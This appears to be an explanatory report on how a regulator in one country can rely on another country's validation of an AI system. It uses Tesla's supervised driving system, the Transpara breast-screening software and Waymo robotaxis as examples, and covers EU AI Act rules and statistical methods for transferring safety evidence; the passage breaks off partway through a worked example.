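# Approving an AI system in a new country when it has already been validated elsewhere

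## What a second approval has to establish

Makers often take an AI system that has passed its tests in one country and offer it in another, where the roads, hospitals, languages and laws differ. The second country's regulator must then decide how far to rely on the first country's findings. Regulators have faced the same question for decades with medicines and cars. It is harder with AI because makers change their software often, and because a system trained on examples may behave unexpectedly in conditions the examples did not cover.

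In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that drives on city streets and motorways while the driver supervises. Finland let Tesla offer it there seven months later, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). When an American company offers its chatbot abroad, answers that are lawful in the United States may be criminal offences in the new market. ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara in RCTs* describes a Swedish trial of Transpara, the company's program for finding cancer on breast scans, in more than 100,000 women. The company offers the same program in the United States.

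The home jurisdiction is the country or legal area that first validated or approved a system, and the host jurisdiction is the one that must now decide whether to admit it. A country's role can change from one decision to another. The Netherlands is the home jurisdiction when Finland decides about Tesla's system, but it was the host when RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, examined a product line that Tesla had first sold in the United States.

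### Validation, certification and the safety case

Validation means finding out whether a system does its job safely in the conditions where people will use it, through track tests, clinical trials or records of use. Certification is a formal statement by an organization that a product meets stated requirements. The two usually go together, but an organization can certify a product after weak validation, and a maker can validate a product thoroughly without seeking a certificate.

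A safety case is the document that should connect them. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* gives nearly the same definition but also requires the argument to be comprehensible, which matters when the reader is a foreign official who took no part in the testing. Heavy industry adopted the method after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and it is now central to the United Nations' rules for automated driving. According to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), those rules took about ten years to write and set no single performance figure for a vehicle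 to reach.

A safety case supports only the claim that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular surroundings, by a standard that somebody has chosen. The system, its use, its surroundings and the standard can each change from one country to another.

### Type approval and self-certification

How much official checking a product has had depends on where it comes from. The European Union requires type approval for vehicles, which means an authority assesses a representative product and gives permission before the maker may sell it. RDW alone issues about 50,000 such approvals a year, for whole vehicles and for components. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, states in its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) that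 it approves no vehicles. The law requires manufacturers to use "reasonable care" when they certify their vehicles, and the agency enforces the rules through compliance tests and civil penalties.

The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, calls the European system "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but verify". It adds that many makers find the American system stricter, though it has an interest in that conclusion. Whichever system is stricter, a car from the United States reaches Europe with no government approval for a European authority to recognise, so the authority has only the evidence the maker is willing to hand over.

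### The evidence and the certificate

People who speak of "accepting a foreign approval" often don't distinguish the evidence from the certificate. The evidence bears on whether the system is safe. The certificate is a legal decision that has no force outside its territory unless another government recognizes it. A regulator may accept either without the other.

American law on medical devices lets evidence travel alone. CustomsMobile's *Research conducted outside the United States* reproduces the federal rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may grant premarket approval, its most demanding form of permission, on foreign clinical data and nothing else, provided that the data apply to the American population and American medical practice, that investigators of recognised competence ran the studies, and that the agency can consider the data valid. Approval by a foreign authority is not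 among the conditions. (Transpara entered by clearance, a separate procedure.)

Whether a certificate counts in another country can depend more on the legal agreement between the countries than on the content of the rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that in June 2026 governments added identical rules for self-driving vehicles to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, makers can sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others "without further controls". The 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition. A maker's certificate could therefore count in one group of countries but not in the other, even though the rules and the safety case are the same.

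A certificate can also expire when the evidence behind it hasn't changed. The Dutch approval of Tesla's system is provisional and depends on a vote of the EU's member states. If they reject it, the approval lapses after six months, according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*. Conversely, a software update can make old test results irrelevant while the certificate remains in force.

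### The transfer argument

A maker who asks a host to admit a system on the strength of work done elsewhere relies on an argument, even if the application never spells it out. This is the transfer argument, and it has five premises:

1. The evidence is sound for the home jurisdiction.
2. The product on offer is the system that the home jurisdiction's evidence is about.
3. The evidence covers the conditions in the host jurisdiction.
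4. The host applies the same standard of safe and lawful behaviour.
5. The host has reason to trust those who vouch for the evidence.

The conclusion is that the host may approve the system without testing it again.

The evidence supports the claim that system S is acceptable by standard T in conditions C. The host needs to know whether system S′ is acceptable by standard T′ in conditions C′. Premises 2, 3 and 4 justify replacing S with S′, C with C′ and T with T′. Premise 1 is the original claim, and premise 5 gives the host reason to believe it.

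Testing covers the host country's conditions only if it reflects how often they occur as well as including them, so a test programme with two icy days does not cover a Finnish winter. Premise 4 is slightly stronger than the argument needs, because a host that was more lenient in every respect could also accept the evidence. But one country's laws are seldom more lenient in every respect. One country may forbid what another permits or requires, and then neither is simply stricter.

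If a premise is false, the evidence from the first country is not enough to decide whether the system is safe in the new one, but this does not mean the system is dangerous. Any one of the five premises can be false while the other four are true.

A host country that only lists its differences from the first country will not catch mistakes in the original evidence that apply equally in both. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW compared data from Teslas without the new system with data from test cars that had it. If the test cars had kept to quieter roads, the comparison would have made the system look better than it was, and it would have been as misleading in Amsterdam as in Helsinki. There is no sign that this happened. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics, and its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs of their own.

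The product up for approval differs from the one that was validated more often than buyers might guess. European and American Teslas run different software, and RDW warns in its *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* that the two versions are not comparable. Just Auto reported that American drivers can choose among five driving modes, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which Tesla does not offer in Europe. Miles driven in America, however many, are therefore evidence about a different product. Products also change over time. Applied Radiology's *Transpara Nets New FDA Clearance for Breast AI* (2024) announced a version of Transpara with an updated algorithm and additional training. Large trials take years, so the version on sale at the end may not be the one used in the trial.

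The breast-scan program is a better example of why host conditions matter. In the Swedish trial, the software sent scans with low risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. The trial found 29 per cent more cancers and 44 per cent less reading work in the group with AI. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* explains that the FDA's clearance in the United States covers use as a reading aid, which the physician consults while interpreting the scan. An American clinic could run the same version, accept every Swedish figure and judge a missed cancer as a Swedish clinic would, and still not know what the program does for a radiologist who reads each scan alone. The saving in work, in particular, depends on two radiologists normally reading each scan.

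Countries can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about the standard it should meet. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), noted that drivers could set Tesla's system to go up to 50 per cent above the speed limit it detected. GoAuto (2026) reported a Swedish objection to letting automated systems systematically exceed legal speeds. Denmark's road authority answered that the driver bears full responsibility for keeping to the limit, and an Estonian official who shared the worry about speeding gave much the same reason for approving the system anyway. Nobody disputed what the system did, so more test drives would not have resolved the disagreement. The same problem can arise with a chatbot. Denying the Holocaust is generally lawful in the United States but a crime in Germany, so a perfect record by the American standard does not show that a chatbot meets the German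 one.

The second authority may also have to decide whether to trust the first. RDW cannot always disclose the substance of its findings, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. Traficom was able to go through the documents with Tesla and RDW. An authority without that access would have only RDW's conclusion. It might be right to accept that conclusion, but it would be relying on RDW's competence and independence, and would need some reason to believe in them. Where the home jurisdiction relies on self-certification, the seller may be the one vouching for the evidence.

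Each failure needs a different remedy. Unsound evidence needs better tests, and conditions missing from the original tests need new ones. An audit or fuller disclosure may resolve distrust. No test can resolve a difference in standards, so either the host has to change its rules or the maker has to change the product. Tesla changed its system before Finland admitted it, so that any speed setting above the limit now returns to zero when the car restarts. This small change means that the car offered in Finland is not exactly the one that RDW tested up to April, so fixing premise 4 has slightly weakened premise 2. Localising a chatbot could weaken premise 2 considerably. Localisation means changing a system's behaviour to fit a country's language, law or customs, and it may involve retraining the model, which may change it in ways that nobody intended.

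### Accepting everything and starting again

A host could avoid all this with a blanket policy. It could admit whatever a foreign authority has approved, which treats all five premises as true, or it could ignore foreign work and test every system from the beginning, which treats the argument as worthless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, found that engineers often handle a self-driving car's safety record in this all-or-nothing way when its operating conditions change. They were considering a change of season, but the same reasoning applies to a change of country.

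Full acceptance is quick and requires almost no work from the host at the outset. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that it leads to overconfidence, because the host claims to know something about its own roads or patients that nobody has measured. Full acceptance also gives makers a reason to apply first wherever scrutiny is lightest, since approval there would open every other market. The 1958 agreement guards against part of this because its members adopt common rules before they honour one another's approvals, but their roads can still differ.

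Repeating the whole validation avoids relying on another country's confidence in the system, but it discards information that somebody has already paid for. A randomised trial of Transpara in five American states will cost $16 million and include hundreds of thousands of mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint’s AI software to be tested in $16M trial*. The FDA did not make the program wait for that trial, but the sum gives an idea of the cost if every country required its own.

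To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driving system has a serious failure less than once in ten million kilometres, a tester needs about thirty million kilometres without such a failure, assuming that the risk is the same on every kilometre. Twenty test cars, each covering 50,000 kilometres a year, would take thirty years. A small country that refused all foreign evidence would have to accept a much weaker assurance, or else approve the system and collect the evidence from public use.

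Delay also does harm, and how much varies widely from case to case. When Traficom weighed how urgent its decision was, it counted about 6,500 Finnish cars that could use Tesla's system, or 0.24 per cent of the passenger cars on the road, so a few more months of study kept the system from relatively few people. But a health service that waits for its own trial of a screening program will miss some cancers the program would have found, if the Swedish gain in detection holds for its patients.

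## The tested system and the conditions its safety claim covers

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Waymo (2026) counted 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026, and calculated that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, the London Assembly Transport Committee (2026) remained unconvinced that results from American cities would necessarily hold on London's complex road network.

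A doubt like that can be about the streets, which may contain things the American record does not cover (premise 3), or about the cars, which may differ from the ones on which the record is based (premise 2).

### Design limits and real surroundings

Engineers state the limits of a driving system as its operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from J3016, a vocabulary published by the engineering association SAE. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2021 edition, which defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A robotaxi is level 4 on SAE's scale, which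 means that it needs no human to take over, but only inside its ODD.

*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a method for writing the conditions down, which J3016 does not. It sorts them into three main groups. Scenery elements are fixed features, including types of road, junctions, lane markings, signs and the language on them, and the side of the road on which traffic travels. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should give the limit as 2.5 millimetres an hour. One limit can also depend on another condition, so that a car may do 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain.

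An operational design domain (ODD) describes a product, whereas an operational domain describes a place, including all its roads, weather and traffic, whether or not any automated car can cope with them. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats the ODD as a subset of the operational domain and argues that ISO misnamed its scheme, since it classifies surroundings rather than systems. The distinction matters when a product moves to a new place, because the ODD changes whenever the maker changes the sensors, but the operational domain of a city such as London does not.

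The target operational domain is the set of real-world conditions that a system may experience during deployment (BSI, 2023), such as particular streets at particular hours. BSI notes that some of these conditions may lie outside the ODD. ISO expects that some always will, because nobody can write an ODD that covers every occurrence, so it calls for the car to have a fallback manoeuvre for when it is outside its limits. Premise 3 is a claim about this target domain. A host that checks only whether its roads fall within the maker's stated ODD has compared them with the conditions the maker intended the system to handle, which may be broader than the conditions anyone has tested.

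### Why a list of conditions is not enough

Shakeri gives a simple operational design domain (ODD) with three statements: the system drives only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Each statement is either true or false at any given time and place. Two motorways could satisfy all three even if one is dry nearly all year and the other is often wet.

Suppose a system has one serious incident per million kilometres on dry roads and ten on wet ones. If 5% of its driving is on wet roads, its overall rate is 1.45 per million kilometres. If 30% is on wet roads, the rate is 3.7, with the same software and the same operational design domain (ODD). ISO defines the target operational domain as a set of conditions, which doesn't include how often each one occurs, so a regulator who wants those frequencies has to ask for them separately.

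For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch treat the ODD as a distribution, of which developers see only a finite sample. A detector is likely to be less accurate at recognising objects that seldom appear in its training data, and a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a common one with mild consequences. Their example is the electric scooter, which was missing from many data sets when it arrived on the streets, so a detector would generally mistake its rider for a pedestrian. In a city with few scooters, people might never notice the mistake, but in a city full of them the car would repeatedly misjudge the speed of other road users.

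### A gap analysis from Phoenix to London

A gap analysis compares the home evidence with the host's target operational domain and rules. Take a robotaxi with a good record in Phoenix, Arizona, whose maker wants to offer it in inner London. (Waymo could add its records from San Francisco and elsewhere, which would shorten the list.)

| Condition in London | Evidence from Phoenix | Result |
|---|---|---|
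| Traffic lights, main roads, parked cars | Ample | Covered |
| Rain | About 30 wet days a year, against more than 100 in London | Covered, but more frequent |
| Cyclists, and people crossing between junctions | Some | Covered, but more frequent |
| Two-way streets with room for one car between parked rows | Little | Covered, but more frequent |
| Traffic on the left, clockwise roundabouts | None | New |
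| British signs and markings, zebra crossings with flashing beacons | None | New |
| British police cordons, sirens and emergency lights | None | New |

For the first row, the host can check the Phoenix results and accept them. For rain, it needs to examine the wet miles separately, because a good average may hide a poor record in the wet, or hardly any record. The new conditions need new tests. Phoenix also supplies plenty of evidence about desert heat and dust storms, which is no use in London, so the total mileage overstates how much of the maker's evidence applies there. Traffic rules and driving customs also differ, but those differences raise questions about standards as much as coverage.

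Driving on the left is only one of the table's seven items, but it changes almost every other row. Oncoming cars appear on the other side, and pedestrians first look the other way before they step out. ISO's scheme also makes direction of travel a small entry, under lanes, and gives all attributes equal importance. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that an ODD describes where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there, and they list 21 behaviours it may need. Among the most complex is the unprotected left turn, which in America crosses oncoming traffic. In London the right turn does, so a record of ten thousand successful left turns in America would be evidence about a different manoeuvre. Engineers can mirror recorded scenes in simulation, but this reverses the writing on signs, and the pedestrians still behave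 as they do in America.

The evidence may also cover several conditions separately but not in combination. The car may have driven in rain, at dusk and near cyclists in Phoenix, but never through a junction with all three at once.

Much of the gap lies in infrastructure that the maker does not control. Abrecht and colleagues describe a car that fails to recognise an unfamiliar sign ordering it to stop, because nobody trained its software on similar signs. The service also needs maps before it can start. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo spent months mapping the city. In London, somebody would have to correct the map whenever a borough moved a kerb. Maintenance also matters. ISO distinguishes clear, blurred, missing and temporary lane markings, but leaves users of the standard to define the quality of signs. Two cities could therefore record the same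 sign quality on the form even if their signs were very different.

Mobile coverage matters because a car that gets stuck may need help from remote staff. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2020 Waymo's remote staff advised the car but did not steer it. Some companies do steer remotely, which needs a fast and stable connection. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) covers one such company in Las Vegas. Its remote drivers became more efficient over roughly their first 300 kilometres and levelled off from about 400, and detailed training on the local area gave better results than other training. A remote crew brought over from another city would have to relearn some of this, even if the cars were identical.

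The London committee heard evidence of disjointed interactions between driverless cars and the emergency services. Enfield Dispatch's *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* reports that a Waymo vehicle veered into an active crime scene in Harlesden, north-west London. One incident is little evidence of how often this will happen, and human drivers do it too. But police officers already know how to wave a human driver back, and they also need to know what to do when the car is empty.

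Waymo compares its cars with American drivers, so its headline percentages depend on where the miles were driven. Britain has fewer than half as many road deaths per mile as the United States, so a robotaxi that was as safe in London as in Phoenix would probably have a smaller advantage over the local drivers.

### How Waymo decides, and how far it has got

Waymo assesses its system's readiness again in each new city. When Webb and colleagues described its method in 2020, the company had driven 20 million miles on public roads with the software in control, only 74,000 of them driverless. Each readiness decision applied to one configuration of the system, on one vehicle platform, for one use in one operational design domain (ODD). Staff reviewed the hardware, the driving behaviour and fleet operations. They used simulation, closed courses and public roads to test whether the car avoided crashes,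 completed its trips without a driver and followed the rules of the road. In a new place, people first drove the cars themselves. Then the software drove with a trained operator ready to take over. The company removed the operator only when it judged that driverless running would create no unreasonable risk. Experience from elsewhere still counted because it had shaped the software, but it never replaced the local stages.

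Waymo puts its system through a formal safety review before deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, which it published in 2025, sets out acceptance criteria that concentrate on the software release. To decide whether to approve each new release, reviewers assess the risk that would remain if it went on the road, including predicted collisions, compliance with road rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. A foreign regulator could use the criteria as a list of documents to request, but those documents would contain Waymo's judgement of its own product.

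In Tokyo, Waymo has closely followed the order of the 2020 paper. According to The Robot Report, the plan was for drivers from Nihon Kotsu, the city's largest taxi company, to begin by driving the cars manually to map seven wards, after which the system would adapt to traffic on the left. The trials began in April 2025. By September 2026 the software was driving with Nihon Kotsu's drivers still on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* makes the 2027 opening conditional on national and local approval and on validation that the company has yet to finish.

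Waymo is behind schedule in London, where it had planned a pilot with passengers for April 2026 and a commercial service for September. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) lists the three approvals Waymo needs. The Vehicle Certification Agency must list the car after finding that it can safely drive itself in London's operational domain. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency must grant a permit, and Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent before the permit can be issued. Nobody had completed any of the three by late August. The permit scheme opened on 15 May, but Popa reported that no operator had finished even its first stage in London by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began paid rides on 3 September, but every car still had a licensed driver at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks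 More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

Because the listing is specific to London, British law makes premise 3 part of the approval, and an American record alone cannot satisfy it. But the delay is not a judgment of Waymo's evidence. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, attributes the delay to infighting at the transport authority and a power struggle at City Hall, as well as technical trouble.

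### When a changed product is still the tested system

Waymo has used the name Waymo Driver for its system across several vehicles. In 2020 the system carried passengers in Chrysler minivans. Waymo later used Jaguars and now also uses the Ojai, a van made by Zeekr that runs the sixth generation of the system. Waymo and Toyota will start testing the system in Japan in 2027, in Toyota's bZ4X (Moon, 2026, *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*). The 270 million miles come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Ojais first made up most of the fleet in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas, which are not in that analysis, so most of the record is presumably about older vehicles.

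The record is still worth something for the new van. If any change at all made a new system, every software update would invalidate all the evidence. A better test is whether the change could affect the claim that each piece of evidence supports. After a software update, a crash test of the body is still valid, but a record of noticing cyclists may not be. If the maker moves a camera, the evidence for everything that depends on that camera's view is in doubt, but the evidence for the brakes still holds. A new kind of sensor is a bigger change. Abrecht and colleagues leave such changes out of their analysis because they would alter the task or relevance of the system's components.

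Retraining is the hardest change to confine. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, adjusts numbers that the model uses in many situations. Training on London roundabouts could therefore change how the car behaves at an ordinary crossroads. The maker can repeat the old tests to look for such side effects, and if the results are the same, this restores much of the old evidence's value for whatever those tests measure. It doesn't restore the evidence from millions of miles on the road, which nobody can repeat for each release.

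### The European Union's rules on changed systems

The EU's AI Act calls a change too large for the old assessment a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Article 43 then requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider settled in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

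Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act. Moving it to a faster server would not normally be a substantial modification, but retraining it on applications from another country would be if the provider had not planned for the retraining and it affected something the Act requires, such as accuracy.

The definition fits the transfer argument less well than its name suggests. An American maker who adapts a system before first offering it in Europe has not modified it in this sense, and needs a full first assessment anyway. A system that moves unchanged from Spain to Finland is not "modified" either, however much the conditions differ. Article 10 partly addresses this by requiring the provider's data to take account of the geographical setting in which the system is meant to work. These rules mostly do not apply to cars, which the Act leaves to the law on vehicle approval.

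For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as the same model when its own provider trains it further. If another company fine-tunes it, that company becomes the provider of a new model, as a rule of thumb, if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training rather than its effect, and a small amount of training can alter the answers that matter to a host country.

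The EU's code of practice for these models, also from July 2025, comes nearer to comparing evidence. It is voluntary. A developer who signs its safety chapter may class a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to one large-scale risk, such as help with making biological weapons. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the code presumes for the developer's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

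- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk.

In return, the developer does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk, though it must still assess the risk itself. If the conditions hold for every risk it has identified, it may also skip the six-monthly update of its report.

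The benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so a low score helps the new model qualify. The rule would make no sense for a driving system or a program that reads breast scans, where a lower score means a worse product. It also doesn't cover most of what changes when a developer adapts a chatbot to a country. A model fine-tuned for Germany could easily qualify by scoring no higher than its parent on biological weapons benchmarks, even if no one had checked whether its answers were lawful in Germany.

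## How much evidence from one place counts in another

A gap analysis shows which of the host country's conditions the home evidence covers, but it doesn't quantify how much that evidence should count. A regulator who receives ten thousand clean trials from abroad still has to decide whether they count as ten thousand local ones, a few hundred or none. Most of the methods for deciding this come from engineers who had to vouch for software in nuclear plants and on railways, and later worked on self-driving cars.

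### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has passed n trials without a failure, where a trial might be a breast scan or a trip across town. Let p be the probability that it fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the system passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that fails once in 1,000 trials, this is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 0.05 when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2. After 2,995 clean trials, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, meaning that a system that fails at least that often would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all. This does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before testing.

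When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about three divided by n. This rule gave the thirty million kilometres in the first section. It also, in effect, gives an estimate from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses that estimate for comparison. For 99% confidence, the three becomes 4.6. Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the software that shuts down the reactor (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*).

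The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure, that the trials are independent, and that the mix of trials matches the mix in actual use. Bishop and Povyakalo take these assumptions from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics. A car's 2,995 successful trips through the same junction on one dry afternoon are not independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains how an assessor can build doubt about independence into the bound. A move to another country usually changes the mix of conditions immediately, which breaks the third assumption.

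### Reweighting for the host

One repair is to divide the system's work into types of scenario, as with the wet and dry roads in the previous section. Let fᵢ be how often type i occurs and qᵢ the probability that the system fails when it does. The overall failure probability is then

Q = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

and a new country changes the f's. Say that adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in the home domain and 9% in the host, and that the system fails in 1 adverse scenario in 1,000 and 1 ordinary scenario in 10,000. At home, Q is 0.14 × 0.001 + 0.86 × 0.0001, or 0.000226. In the host it is 0.000181, a fifth lower.

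That calculation requires the q's, which can't be determined from a record with no failures of either type. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out the worst case consistent with such a record. Their bound, at 95% confidence, is three times the largest value obtained by dividing each type's frequency in the host by the number of clean trials of that type. With 2,995 home trials, about 419 of them adverse, ordinary scenarios give the largest value and the bound is 0.00106. This is 6% higher than the bound at home, even though the host has a smaller share of adverse scenarios, because the system's hidden weakness might lie in ordinary scenarios, which are more common in the host. If the move went the other way, from 9% adverse to 14%, the bound would rise by 56%.

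Rare types can raise the bound far more. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 6 of 3,000 tests belong to a type that makes up 0.2% of expected use. If that type turns out to make up 10.2%, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000. With another 300 tests of that type, it would have been 2.2 in 1,000.

### A scenario type that never occurred at home

Now suppose that 1% of the host's scenarios are of a type that never occurs in the home domain, while the rest keep their 9-to-91 proportions. Nobody has observed the system on this type, so it might fail every time, which adds 1 percentage point to the bound. The bound is then about 1.1% with 2,995 home trials and still 1% with a hundred million, ten times the failure probability that the maker wanted to rule out.

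Thirty trials of the new type without a failure would bring the bound back to roughly 1 in 1,000 by the same rule (3 × 0.01/30 = 0.001). A few local tests of situations missing from the earlier validation can therefore lower the bound when no amount of driving elsewhere could. The tests need to be a fair sample. A fleet can easily find thirty roundabouts, but it might take months to encounter thirty police cordons.

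Nobody expects a competent car to crash at every unfamiliar sign, and simulation or knowledge of the design may well justify a limit below 100% for the new type. But the approval then depends on the simulation or the design argument, so the host should examine that instead of the mileage.

Deciding what counts as a type is harder. Every scenario in London involves traffic on the left. If left-hand traffic is a separate type, it makes up 100% of the host domain, and the record from Phoenix sets no upper limit on the failure rate in London. If the engineers treat only turns and roundabouts as new, much of the record still applies. Very narrow types make every situation new, but broad types can combine situations in which the system may fail at quite different rates. The formula is correct for any division, so the result doesn't show whether the division is sound, and the host needs to see the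 reasons for it as well.

Applying evidence from one country to another requires detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned move. A coarse log might record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily. They found that assessors who tried to use such data cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Reweighting trials to match conditions in the new country also requires a record of the conditions in each trial, so a regulator who receives only the total mileage and a count of failures cannot do it.

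### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied the same problem in general form: when does an experiment in one population give the answer for another? For two populations that differ in their mix of ages, *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives this formula, which sums over every age group z:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P stands for probabilities in the home population and P* for those in the host. The outcome y is a failure in this case. do(x) means that somebody puts system x into use, as opposed to observing places that had already chosen it. If z is a type of scenario instead of an age group, P(y | do(x), z) is the failure probability q for that type and P*(z) is its frequency f in the host, so the formula is the reweighting sum in different notation.

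The causal version is useful because it makes the conditions explicit. Within each type, the system must fail as often in the host country as at home, so any other difference between the countries may affect failures only by changing how often the types occur. Every type found in the host country must also have occurred at home, or P(y | do(x), z) cannot be estimated for that type. Somebody must have measured how often each type occurs in the host country. The system x must be the same throughout, which is premise 2.

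*The Do-Calculus Revisited* also covers populations that differ in other ways, where reweighting can mislead. Two countries might have identical weather but record "adverse" conditions at different thresholds. The home result then carries over unchanged, and reweighting it by the recorded frequencies would introduce an error. The system may also change the conditions it encounters. If a car's cautious driving provokes other drivers to overtake, the result should be reweighted by how often they overtake on host roads when the car is present, which the host country cannot measure before admitting the car.

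To keep track of such cases, researchers draw a selection diagram, a chart of causes and effects that marks where the two populations may differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a procedure for determining from the diagram whether a result can transfer and, if it can, deriving the formula. In the easiest case, which *External Validity* (2015) calls direct transportability, the relation is the same in both places and needs no adjustment. The procedure assumes that the diagram is correct, so any difference nobody has marked is treated as absent. Drug regulators have long checked for unmarked differences with bridging studies, small local trials that test whether a foreign result holds.

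### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound is based only on the trial results, not on anything else an assessor knows. Bayesian methods can use that other knowledge. They start from a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure probabilities, and update it with the results. But when there are no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can defend a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would give.

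Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied this method in August 2026 to a car whose surroundings change. Let X be its failure probability per scenario in the old conditions and Y the failure probability in the new ones. In their example the assessor holds three beliefs:

- X is at most 1 in 10,000, with probability 0.8.
- Y is at most 1 in 10,000, with probability 0.8.
- Y is no greater than X, with probability 0.9. This is the "no worse than" belief, and its probability has the symbol φ.

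The goal is to show that Y is at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose the car passes all n trials in the old conditions and all m in the new ones. The method multiplies the prior weight of each possible pair of values (X, Y) by (1 − X)ⁿ(1 − Y)ᵐ, the chance that a car with those failure probabilities would pass every trial. The posterior confidence is the share of the resulting total weight on pairs where Y is at most 1 in 1,000. Finally, the method searches the admissible priors for the one that makes this share smallest.

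In one reported analysis with 200 clean trials in the new conditions, confidence rises only from 0.844 to about 0.899 as the number of old trials increases from 0 to 1,000. Overall, 1,000 old trials could replace about 120 new ones, or roughly eight old trials for each new one.

Even these modest figures look too high. The paper omits its proof and cites earlier work instead. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), one of the works cited, had solved the problem for the same three constraints. With the numbers from the 2026 example, the 2021 paper's worst-case prior puts all belief on four possibilities. The last two columns give their weights after 200 host trials and either 1,000 or 10,000 home trials, all clean.

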